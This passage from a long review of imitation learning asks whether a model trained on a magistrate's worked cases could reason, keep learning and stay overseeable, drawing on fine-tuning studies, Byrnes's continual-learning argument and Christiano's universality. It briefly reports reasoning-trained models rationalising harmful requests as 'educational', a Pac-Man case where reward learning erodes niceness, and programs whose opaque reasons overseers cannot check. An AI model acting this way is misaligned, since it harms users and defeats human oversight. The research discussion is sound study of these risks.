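Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a very similar comparison in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They gave 20,480 mathematics questions to Qwen3-32B, a language model, and kept only solutions with correct answers. Each solution began with a long passage of thinking and ended with a step-by-step summary. They then trained other models on either the whole solutions or the summaries alone. They also trained models on full solutions to Countdown, a toy arithmetic game. The table shows the percentage of problems that the trained models solved on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on a set of programming problems.

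| Training data | Qwen3-14B, AIME | Qwen3-14B, programming | InternLM2.5-20B, AIME | InternLM2.5-20B, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 14.7 | 37.5 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Summaries only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 5.0 | 17.9 |
| Thinking and summaries | 66.0 | 55.1 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Countdown, with thinking | 41.7 | 43.8 | 2.3 | 22.1 |

Training on the summaries, which contained the main steps, raised Qwen3-14B's AIME score by only about two points, compared with 51 for the full solutions. Training on mathematics with the thinking included also made both models better at programming, which the data didn't cover. So the models probably picked up habits that are useful in many subjects, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. However, a model trained on long solutions also writes much more before it answers, and some of the gain may come from this extra working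 rather than from better habits.

Training on reasoning can also teach bad habits. Ren and colleagues found that models trained on mathematical thinking became more willing to answer harmful requests. The models would reason that the request might be "for educational purposes" and then comply. Safety dropped much less when the training data left out the thinking.

### A thousand examples, and what the model knew already

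Early experiments suggested that imitation taught models little except style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the new models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tasks the training data barely covered, imitation closed little or none of the gap between the models and ChatGPT. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues trained a much larger model on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, and people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and that later examples mainly teach it what style to answer in.

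Two years later, similarly small datasets seemed to teach reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 after it, or 17 when the researchers made it generate longer reasoning. *LIMO* (2025), by Ye and colleagues, reported that a model trained on 817 solutions scored 57% on the same examination. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that fewer than a thousand examples are often enough, and mentions an extreme case that used ten.

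These results may overstate how much a model can learn from a thousand examples, because the base model may already have been able to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that the thousand solutions only teach a model to write out, as an explicit chain of thought, reasoning that it learned from the mathematics, code and arguments in its pretraining data. In that case, the full dataset is trillions of tokens plus a thousand examples.

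Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) turned this objection into a measurement in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and then ask how much shorter that program can be if it has access to a trained model. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so they built programs containing compressed training data, prompts or changes to the model, and measured their lengths. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. At five bits a word, that is the information in a thousand 240-word notes. But models fresh from pretraining typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and only models that had already had further training reached theirs with so little. The tasks were school mathematics, translation and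 following instructions, so these figures don't show how much information a model would need to reason like a particular magistrate.

A more direct test is to change what the base model knows and keep the worked examples the same. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) did this with a small Llama model, which then went through reinforcement learning with scarce, noisy or self-generated feedback. Training on worked reasoning produced only modest gains by itself. The model improved under all three kinds of feedback only if it had also been pretrained further on relevant material. Even with that pretraining, examples without the reasoning did little.

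*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier controlled experiment in which researchers pretrained a model on error-free mathematical solutions, so it never saw anyone correct a mistake. Short training afterwards did not teach it to correct errors. Adjusting the whole model worked only when the later training lasted about as long as the pretraining.

Another way to deal with the objection is to train a model from scratch. *It's All Training* (2026) did this with a 600-million-parameter model, using synthetic questions and answers with reasoning in one run and without it in the other, and keeping everything else the same. Leaving out the reasoning lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 24.3% to 22.0%. Factual recall hardly changed, but the score on a set of nuclear science questions fell by ten points. The comparison is clean because neither model could have acquired the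 skill in an earlier stage of training, but the overall effect and the model are both small.

The objection is therefore mostly right about the very small datasets. A thousand solutions can make a model use skills it already has, but may do little for one that lacks them. Style also seems to need fewer examples than reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which a model's format and style stopped improving after about a hundred examples, while its reasoning kept improving with more. A thousand of the magistrate's worked cases might be enough to show the base model how she weighs costs against risks if it already knows how to weigh them, but probably not if it has never seen anyone doubt a contractor's estimate.

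### Why the examples must differ

A worked solution shows how to solve one problem, and a model can learn the steps without learning when to use them. The best-known evidence that variety helps is an experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni. According to Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do*, they taught a small transformer that had never trained on ordinary text to interpret made-up languages. In one language, "dax" meant a red dot and "fep" meant that the dot before it should appear three times, so "dax fep" meant three red dots. The model saw a few phrases with the dots they represented and then had to interpret new phrases.

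Lake and Baroni trained a model on many small grammars, changing the meanings of words such as "dax" from one to the next. If "dax" had always meant red, the model could have memorised it. Because the meanings changed, the model could do well only by working them out from the examples in front of it. At its best it interpreted every new phrase correctly, compared with about 81% for 25 human participants and 58% for GPT-4. When the training data included typical human mistakes, the model also made those mistakes about as often as people do.

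The varied training helped the model only with the kinds of variation it included. The model failed on longer sequences and on words that had not been introduced. Similarly, a dataset of many small moral puzzles might teach a model to apply unfamiliar principles to small moral puzzles without making it any better at applying them to a hundred pages of transit plans.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) tested how many different tasks are enough for a very simple kind of task. Each task was a different linear formula, which a transformer had to infer from a few examples. Networks trained on too few formulas treated every new one as if it were one they had seen. Above a threshold in the tens of thousands, they could handle formulas from outside the training set almost as well as a standard statistical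 method. A finite number of tasks was therefore enough to learn a skill that applies to infinitely many. But linear formulas differ from each other in only a few numbers, and nobody knows how many numbers it would take to describe how the magistrate's cases differ.

Ren and colleagues also compared variety with repetition. With the number and size of training updates fixed, training on 2,500 solutions eight times gave an AIME score of 61.7%, while training on 20,000 solutions once gave 48.0%. Long reasoning is evidently hard to learn in one pass. Training on all 20,000 solutions eight times, which took larger updates, raised the score to 66.0%, so the extra variety still helped.

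Variety of subject matter may also matter less than it seems. Qwen3-14B improved more at competition mathematics from training on reasoning about one toy game than from training on tidy summaries of thousands of mathematics problems. InternLM2.5-20B did not show this advantage, and the game barely improved its AIME score. A strong base model can apparently transfer reasoning habits between subjects, but Ren and colleagues found that weaker ones tend to copy the length of the solutions without the habits.

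### The reasons people give

In most of these experiments, a computer program or a language model wrote the reasoning. A language model's reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how it reached its answer, but the model does have that reasoning as input when it produces each word of the answer. A person, by contrast, may write down her reasons after she has already made up her mind on other grounds.

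Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everybody denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation think of a plausible reason for their choice, much as an outsider would, rather than observing what caused it.

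Suppose the magistrate tends to prefer whichever transit design she reads about last. One day she reads about the trams last, chooses them, and writes that they will carry more passengers. Another day she reads about the buses last, chooses them, and writes that they are cheaper. A model trained on both records will learn to give the kinds of reasons she gives, but those reasons don't explain why passengers mattered more on one day and cost on the other. The model would have to infer the effect of reading order from her choices alone, which is like solving the parity puzzle without the running totals.

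We might not want the model to copy this preference. If she would be embarrassed to learn about it, her written reasons may be a better guide than her choices to the judgement she wants to exercise. But a model that followed those reasons consistently would answer differently from her, so it would score lower on a test that counted matching answers.

Written reasons also leave out tacit knowledge, and they are usually too short. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that human solutions can be so concise, or so unlike a model's own way of reasoning, that a model learns only to imitate their surface features. But a complete record may contain too much. In a pilot study, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found some support for the idea that models learn better after researchers cut redundant stretches. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning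 Large Language Models* reports that reasoning can be too short or too long, and that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

Recording people's thoughts while they work may help. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. The recordings would include the false starts that a later explanation leaves out, though they still wouldn't reveal an influence that the person never notices, such as the position of the stockings.

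Collecting such records is expensive. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered $200,000 for the first parts of a dataset of interactive stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, and another $1 million to anyone who could produce a larger version. The institute wanted to test whether training models to produce visible thoughts would make them easier to understand. An author can write thoughts that lead clearly to the next part of a story, which is what a model needs to learn from. These thoughts show how somebody could have arrived at the next part, but the author may have arrived there another way. Language models now write reasoning far more cheaply than people do, so researchers like Ren and colleagues use model-written reasoning instead. Their datasets contain nothing about the magistrate, but they are good for teaching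 mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### A thousand cases from the magistrate

The magistrate's million quick answers took about four years. In the same time she could work through a thousand cases at a day each. The evidence suggests that these cases would probably be more useful, provided that the base model can already do most of what they require. The designers could check this first by asking the model to perform single steps, such as finding the weak point in a cost estimate. If it can't do a step, they would have to train it much more on that skill, using other people's work, before her cases would help.

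She should take notes as she works, recording the questions she asks, the documents she opens and the ideas she gives up. The cases should differ in the kinds of step they need as well as in subject. Fifty parking disputes would mostly exercise the same few steps, whereas a transit plan, a custody dispute and a forged will would each need some that the others don't. The designers should also hold back whole kinds of case for testing, because a model trained on forty-five parking disputes will easily handle the other five.

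The designers can also test the notes by hiding her verdict in each case and asking somebody else to predict it, first from the case alone and then from the case and her notes. If the notes don't improve the predictions, they probably leave out whatever decided her verdict. The designers could look for influences she doesn't notice by varying details that shouldn't matter, such as which of two proposals she reads last, and checking whether her verdicts change across many similar cases. They would then have to decide whether the model should learn those influences or only the reasons she wrote down.

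## Imitating a person who goes on learning

Suppose the magistrate finishes her thousand cases and then spends a year studying soil mechanics because she suspects the council's engineers misled her about the tramway. When the next ground survey arrives, she notices at once that nobody drilled near the river. She would have missed this a year earlier, and a faithful model of her thousand cases will still miss it.

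For someone who keeps learning, the input-output function P(a | q, c) becomes P(a | q, c, h), where h is everything she has taken in since the recording ended. Resetting her after each question, as the finite table required, would remove h, but she would never learn any soil mechanics. At ten bits a second, a year of waking life adds about 2 × 10⁸ bits to h, as much information as 42 million words of text. She lives through that year only once, so her record can show how she learned soil mechanics but not how she would have learned accountancy. To predict her answers after a different year, a model would need to capture how she learns in general.

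### Byrnes's argument

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. He uses "real" continual learning to mean a process that permanently changes the learner's weights, or internal numbers, so that the learner gets better the longer the process runs. The learner gains new ways of thinking as well as new facts, builds on what it learned earlier, and can discover things that nobody has shown it. Byrnes gives the example of a fifteen-year-old who becomes a world expert by thirty-five, and says no system of notes could replace those twenty years of learning.

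Byrnes's main illustration is a deep Q network, a kind of program from 2013 that learns Atari games by trial and error. It starts the game Breakout with random weights and improves over a million iterations. Suppose researchers train a transformer to predict each of its moves, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on. The transformer might copy the network's play at any stage covered by its training data. The network itself would continue to improve over the next ten million moves and find strategies that appear nowhere in that data, but Byrnes thinks the transformer would not.

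1. The network improves through millions of changes to its weights, each of which depends on earlier ones.
2. A transformer with fixed weights can imitate this only in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.
3. Training selects the best imitation that a transformer can compute in this way. No practical transformer can run a different large learning algorithm inside itself for millions of steps, so even the best imitation will be poor.
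4. The only practical way to find out where such an algorithm leads is to run it, with real changes to real weights.
5. Anyone who does that is using the learning algorithm itself, not an imitation of it.
6. People also learn by making lasting changes, in their case to their brains, so the argument applies to imitating them.

Step 3 of this argument fails for Solomonoff's ideal predictor, because the rules it averages include the deep Q network and the procedure that updates the network's weights. With enough data, the predictor would also predict the network's later improvement. Byrnes accepts this and limits his claim to systems that somebody could build.

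He thinks a language model can imitate an ordinary person, Joe, as he is today. It can also imitate Joe after a month of introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, because its training data already include what he would have learned. But he thinks it can't imitate the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would carry over to Joe spending years on a field that nobody has written about. By the same reasoning, a model could imitate the magistrate after her year of soil mechanics if its designers told it what she had studied.

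Byrnes also gives a chess version. A transformer trains on the full record of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, as it rises from beginner to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. The transformer must then keep improving to 3500 with its weights fixed. Under the usual rating formula, a player at 3500 would score about 99.7% against one at 2500, so success would be easy to recognise. Byrnes is confident the transformer would fail. Cole Wyeth, whose plan for safe AI relies on imitating people, expects a future imitator could succeed, but says it might need the same simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero.

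### Linear algebra from textbooks alone

Byrnes proposes a test of whether a model can learn a subject without changing its weights. Researchers would remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a dataset, then train a language model on the rest. They would then put linear-algebra textbooks in the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time, and ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer directly.

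Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and what it computes in a late layer can't reach the earlier layers at the next token. A learner must understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks that the whole chain needs more steps than the layers allow. The model's weights would also stay fixed as it processed the books. A student would need weeks with the same books, but her brain would change as she read, so a sentence that meant nothing to her at first might make sense a month later.

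Byrnes said nobody had run this test. A similar test is possible with language models trained only on texts from before a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested a series of such models on short programming problems in Python, a language that didn't exist until decades later. They gave each model a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each problem.

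These models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web, which contains plenty of code. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions.

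The result fits Byrnes's prediction but is a weak test of it, because a model can learn much less from a few examples than from a textbook. The models also learned from badly scanned pages. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues found that their models improved slowly but steadily with scale. If larger models began to write long and original programs from examples alone, that would count against Byrnes's prediction.

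Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. The 13-billion-parameter model contains knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a filter for anachronisms. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events, since any knowledge of events after the cutoff must come from later text. But this check works only if the model can recall earlier events, because a model that retains few facts from its training data would pass however much later text had leaked.

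Researchers also measure a model's surprise at descriptions of events after its training cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which concerns a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, found that relative surprise rose after that date even for models trained on later text, including one whose training data contained the test text. Rising surprise is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing about later events.

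Linear algebra would be awkward to exclude with a date limit, because mathematicians were already writing about matrices in the nineteenth century. Researchers would have to use very old texts, of which there are fewer, or remove the subject from modern ones. They could instead choose a newer subject, as Levine and colleagues did with programming.

Someone has also trained a model on text from before 1900 to reason about later discoveries in physics. Its maker's description, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, reports that reinforcement learning taught the model to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect conflict with the physics it knew. The model scored 0.58 on the associated physics evaluation. But this training changed the model's weights, and its maker chose the contradictions with hindsight, so the result doesn't show what a model with fixed weights could learn from a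 book.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) goes further than Byrnes's test in one respect. Its model trains only on synthetic sequences, then has to infer the structure of a natural language from the context alone. This is some evidence that a model can learn structure in an entirely new domain without changing its weights. However, learning to predict text requires much less than building on a mathematical theory, where each idea depends on several others.

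### Notes and stored activations

Several people replied to step 3 that a transformer can do more than a single pass through its layers allows. It can write down an idea that emerged in a late layer, and its early layers can then use that text when it computes the next token. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out a chain of a million layer-steps. Writing out the running totals had a similar effect in the parity puzzle.

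Byrnes answers that the notes are only an extension of the textbook. If the model couldn't make sense of the textbook, it won't make sense of its own notes on eigenvectors either, because the weights that process them haven't changed. He compares this to a student who sends her notes back in time to herself before the course. The notes would save her little work, because she would still need weeks to learn the concepts.

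The reply defeats the argument if the argument rests only on the number of layers. Byrnes grants that a language model could use its context to emulate a Turing machine, though he doesn't consider this realistic. He still has a point about efficiency. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a single training step can adjust billions of weights. Notes work well for carrying forward a lesson like "check for boreholes near the river", but less well for the magistrate's sense of when a survey has been too convenient.

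A tree of copies has this problem too, because each copy can pass on only what she writes down. The magistrate can't master soil mechanics in fifteen minutes, even with an excellent textbook, and neither can the next copy. If each copy had a year, she could study before answering, but a model would then have to imitate that whole year.

A second reply, to step 2, is that stored activations can substitute for changed weights. As a transformer reads, it stores numbers for each token, called the KV cache, and uses them when processing every later token. One critic argued that there is little difference in principle between updating the cache and updating the weights when it comes to predicting the next token. If a model wrote a clear explanation of matrices, the numbers stored for the explanation's final full stop might represent the whole concept.

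This reply has a weakness, because what a transformer stores at each layer reflects only the processing in the layers below. The richest information is therefore available only late in the next token's pass, when few layers are left to build on it. A different design could feed the last layer's results back to the first. Byrnes accepts that a network with a billion stored numbers could in principle imitate another learner's billion weights. But he doubts training would ever find such a solution, and he expects running it would take an absurd amount of computation.

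Byrnes's critics also suggested that reinforcement learning could select for learning in context. A model that works on one project for weeks will earn more reward if it learns from its mistakes along the way. Byrnes thinks no training method can get a transformer to run a large learning algorithm in its activations, and one critic conceded that this kind of selection is inefficient.

Training can at least change how models use their context. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts in which copying a nearby example gave one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gave another. About a third preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference and the rest preferred the answer based on the whole prompt. Training on synthetic documents containing definitions of endings, followed by questions about them, moved models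 towards answers based on the whole prompt. But the skills could develop separately, so improving at one doesn't show that a model has become a better learner in general.

Another critic worried that, ten years ago, the same argument would have seemed to rule out imitating eight hours of expert programming, which involves getting to know an unfamiliar code base. Byrnes replied that a system trained on two billion lines of code, which would take a person a century to read without sleeping, could do such work without learning anything new. His reply is plausible, but he could say the same of almost any success, which makes his view harder to refute. The linear-algebra test avoids this problem by fixing beforehand what the model doesn't know.

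### Training on the history of a learner

Experiments from 2022 showed that transformers can do some learning in their activations. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out one step of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, on small line-fitting problems. At one step per layer, a hundred layers would give about a hundred steps, compared with the million in the Breakout example. Byrnes cites this work and thinks future models might imitate what a group of brilliant people could work out in a minute, but not what they could work out in a century.

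In the same year, Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind tried almost exactly what Byrnes says can't work, using a method they called algorithm distillation. They recorded reinforcement-learning programs as they improved at many small tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. In one task, the program had to find an invisible goal on a nine-by-nine grid. Given a new goal, the transformer wandered at first but soon went straight to the right square, although its weights were fixed. Laskin and colleagues concluded that it had learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needed less experience than the original.

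Critics answered that the tasks were too simple and too alike to show this. The room has only 81 squares, so the transformer could have learned to search it and return to wherever it found the reward. It would then have copied that strategy from its teachers rather than learned how to discover strategies. Its speed doesn't show that it learned to discover them either. Someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game opponent may win on the second attempt, but only because the friend has already found the opponent's weak point.

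Byrnes proposes ending the teacher's record well before the teacher has mastered the task, to see whether the student improves beyond the best play in that record. One of his critics thought a later experiment had passed this test, but withdrew the claim after working out that the student had probably also trained on the teacher's later progress. The same critic pointed to OmniRL, which trained on randomly generated tasks and then adapted to quite different ones. It didn't outperform good programs trained specifically for those tasks.

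Another reader built a small network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network trained on runs of 50 choices and kept learning sensibly up to the hundredth, so a network can imitate a learning process for longer than its examples lasted. But that rule needs only a record of how often each machine was tried and what it paid out, whereas AlphaZero's learning changes a network of about 30 million weights. No example in this dispute clearly passes Byrnes's test for a learning process nearly that large.

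### In the context or in the weights

Putting knowledge in the weights doesn't guarantee that a model can use it well. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught people and three language models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by their skill at chess. The learners saw only comparisons between neighbours, always in the same order, and then had to judge reversed comparisons and comparisons between Americans further apart in the ranking.

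Further training on these comparisons gave the models perfect scores on the sentences they had seen, but they did no better than chance on reversed ones. Their overall accuracy was 79% when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley and 73% when it put Presley first. The 54 people who had learned the original sentences scored 90% and 86% respectively. When the models were given the sentences in their context instead, they learned them faster than people did. They also generalised better than after further training, but still not as well as people.

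The most successful people combined the comparisons into a single ranking. Models given that ranking in their context could match them, but didn't construct it themselves, whether they learned the comparisons through changes to their weights or from their context. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. Still, the experiment is evidence against the simple view that changing the weights produces understanding while the context holds only information.

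Designers can also move knowledge from the context into the weights. In context distillation, they train a model to give the same answers without a document as it gave with the document in its context. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, is meant to be much faster. A second network takes in a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to the language model's weights, approximating the effect of thousands of ordinary training steps.

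Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. It removes the objection that new knowledge stays in the context, but the second network is fixed after training, so its guesses may be poor for a subject unlike any it trained on. One reader suggested training a similar network on the weight changes of thousands of learners and applying it repeatedly. That network would face the original difficulty in another form, because it would have to predict useful changes for stages that no learner in its data had reached.

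*What are the real problems of continual learning?* reviews notes, compressed caches and distillation as ways for a model to keep learning, and concludes that it isn't clear whether any of them fundamentally solves the problem. A model can't keep an unlimited number of notes in its context or train on every conversation. The essay gives more reason for optimism about catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on old ones, because large pretrained models suffer from it much less than small ones. It identifies cumulative learning as the weakest point. In cumulative learning, each subject makes the next one easier, the way knowing hundreds of mathematical ideas helps a mathematician learn another.

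There is some evidence that ordinary training already has this effect. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers filtered most documents about the programming language Rust out of a 7-billion-parameter model's training data, and later restored them. The model then gained the missing knowledge from only a few per cent of the Rust text that a model learning from the start had needed. This suggests that a model trained without linear algebra could learn it quickly if its designers let its weights change. The finding doesn't apply to a model whose weights are fixed, or to one that has to invent the subject.

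### Adding a learning algorithm

Byrnes expects somebody to build an AI system that learns continually, with its own code for updating its weights as it works. One critic sketched how a language model might teach itself the board game Go in this way. It could write out a position with an estimated value for every point, look ahead at 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each, and then correct its first estimates. The 196 resulting positions would fit in a context of 200,000 tokens. Training on the corrected estimates would improve the model's play, and it could then repeat the process. Byrnes had no particular objection, because the model would improve by training on its own results and not by imitating anyone.

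If designers add such an algorithm to an imitator of the magistrate, the argument that imitation is safe no longer applies to the resulting system. Byrnes imagines people who are always nice to the ghosts when they play Pac-Man. A model that imitates them will be nice too. But if it then improves by reinforcement learning, with the game's score as its reward, it will soon stop being nice, because niceness earns no points. An imitator of the magistrate that went on learning by maximising the council's approval could lose her scruples in the same way.

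Wyeth wants a system that is trained by imitation alone but also learns as people do. Its designers would use records of people's behaviour to search a large family of learning algorithms for the one that best matches human learning. The system's weights might change during use, but by a rule fitted to how people change. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the family includes human learning. That is a big assumption, because nobody can describe human learning well enough to be sure of including it.

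Even then, imitation would provide less guidance as time went on. The magistrate's record can't show what she would think of trams after a thousand years of study. Wyeth doubts that a system could faithfully imitate a person for that long, and points out that it isn't clear what the right answer would be, since nobody has lived a thousand years.

Researchers could test over a year whether an imitator learns as people do. They could record fifty people's answers before, during and after the same course in soil mechanics, train the imitator on forty of them, and give it the other ten people's earlier answers and the course materials. If it learns as people do, it should end up giving the same answers as each person, including wrong ones on points that person never understood. A system with a separate learning algorithm might get better marks than all ten people, but it would imitate each of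 them less accurately.

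## Whether human judgement is enough for a universal system

A model that answered every question as the magistrate would, and learned new subjects as she does, might still fail on a hard enough problem. If it copies her perfectly, a tree of such models can solve only what a tree of magistrates could. Whether the system is universal then depends on what people can do, and more data won't help.

### Knowing whatever a program knows

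In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano makes this question more precise by comparing a group of people with a computer program. Suppose the council buys a program that forecasts building costs. If the program has detected that lines beside rivers go over budget, the magistrates should be able to find this out too. Otherwise the program might recommend something harmful for reasons they cannot see. Christiano calls a question-answering system A ascription universal if it is at least as well informed as any simpler computation C that it examines.

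We find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, so we may use any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to it. With a chess program, for example, we could assume that it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position, or assume that it is trying to look human and infer what it must believe about people. A has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any of these methods ascribes to C.

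A can't be more accurate than C on every question, because even a poor forecaster is sometimes lucky. Christiano therefore asks which of them an observer would trust. Let X be a quantity such as the cost of the tramway, and let Φ be any suitably simple fact about what A and C believe. A dominates C if, for every X and Φ,

𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ]

where 𝔼 is the observer's expectation and 𝔼ᴬ is A's. If the observer learns that A expects a cost of 900 million and C expects 1,200 million, she should expect 900 million. If she would raise her estimate to 1,000 million, she thinks C has picked up something that A missed, and A doesn't dominate C.

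No fixed system can dominate every program, because someone can always write a more complex program. Christiano therefore lets A's resources grow with the complexity of C. He hopes that, for some constant k, an idealised tree of people with a budget of kn could dominate a similar tree with a budget of n, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine with only a modest slowdown.

### Boreholes and budgets

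This is a version of Christiano's simplest case, with invented details. The council's program searched through simple rules until it found one that predicted which past tramways had gone over budget. Under this rule, a survey with few boreholes has probably missed some soft ground, and a line built on unexpected soft ground will go over budget. The rule predicts an overrun for the council's line, so we can ascribe to the program the belief that the route has undiscovered soft ground. The magistrates have the same old records but have never thought about boreholes.

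1. The copies find the rule's two premises, either by examining the program or by searching for explanations of the records themselves.
2. They follow the deductions for each past tramway and work out how probable its record would be if the premises were true. Suppose that each of twenty records is twice as probable with the premises as without them.
3. By Bayes's theorem, the twenty records together multiply the odds in favour of the premises by 2²⁰, or about a million. If the group began at 1,000 to 1 against, it is now at about 1,000 to 1 in favour.
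4. The copies apply the premises to the council's line and conclude that it probably has undiscovered soft ground.

This works because people can follow the rule's reasoning. Christiano also considers a program that makes its predictions by simulating every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking. The simulation implies a great deal about Alice and Bob, but the group would have to find out which patterns of atoms correspond to which facts about them. In his hardest example, a program forecasts the stock market by filling in a table with numbers that satisfy certain mathematical constraints. The group can learn from experience that the forecasts are good, but it must also work out what the other numbers in the table mean and whether to trust them, perhaps without any argument for why the method works. Christiano is tentatively optimistic that a group could keep up with a program that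 designs new programs, because the group could learn the first program's reasons for predicting that the new ones will work. He is much more worried about opaque programs that "just work".

Limiting what the copies may read protects them from attacks but takes away knowledge like the translator's French. Someone with that knowledge wouldn't consider the group universal, because they would know things it doesn't. Christiano suggests judging the group from the viewpoint of somebody equally limited. One commenter saw no reason to trust such a viewpoint. Christiano answered that if somebody who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to be safe, it probably is, although it might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. This seems too hopeful if the limited observer lacks the ability to notice ambiguity, which matters in nearly every subject.

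### Does a program have beliefs?

Other commenters doubted that we can ascribe beliefs to computations. One asked whether a program that adds two numbers believes the rules of addition, and whether a program that converts images from one format to another believes that the second format is better. Christiano replied that he doesn't assume there is a fact about what a program believes. A has to be at least as well informed as the program under every reasonable interpretation of its beliefs, and silly interpretations don't make this harder. If somebody insists that the adding program has views on what pleases God, A can easily be better informed, because nothing in the program makes those views accurate.

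Armstrong compared ascribing beliefs with inferring preferences, and he and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't determine preferences. Considering all reasonable interpretations avoids choosing the right one, but we still have to decide which are reasonable. A sufficiently elaborate code could translate the digits of π into next year's share prices, and A couldn't be expected to match those. Christiano rules this out by requiring that the ascription itself doesn't do the difficult part of producing the beliefs. He has no exact test for that and calls it the most informal part of his definition.

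The definition also depends on what the observer knows. If she tosses a coin and hides the result, A can't match her knowledge of it, so A fails the test even though its ignorance is harmless. Christiano expects a better definition to remove this dependence, perhaps by defining justified belief directly, which philosophers have long found difficult.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He thinks that human thought made a "jump to universality" similar to one in the history of computing. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to print mathematical tables. He later realised that if a machine could punch new cards for its own use and choose which card to read next, it could compute anything that a human clerk could.

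Deutsch argues, roughly, that an alien mind could be better than ours in only two ways. It might have more speed and memory, but we can make up for that with computers. Or it might have thoughts that we could never understand, even with help. He rejects the second possibility because he thinks it would mean that part of the world has no explanation.

The second half of this argument is less convincing than the first. A universal computer could carry out an alien's reasoning, and so could the magistrate if she followed Minsky's 28-entry card for long enough, but neither would understand the result just by doing so. An explanation might exist but be too long for any person to grasp as a whole.

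Even if Deutsch is right, his claim sets no limit on how long people would need. A group that took a thousand years to work out why the council's program predicts an overrun would satisfy Deutsch but not Christiano, who wants the group to need only slightly more resources than the program. Deutsch also thinks people make progress by guessing new explanations and criticising them over generations. A model gains this ability only if it copies how people change their minds, which is the problem of continual learning again.

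### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how imitated people could achieve anything that took real understanding. He imagined copies of an agent that each run for one day, starting with only arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how such copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, when no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone without calculus to use it. Yudkowsky concluded that the copies could succeed only by carrying out a program they didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. Their good intentions would then give no protection, because none of them could tell whether the program served good or evil.

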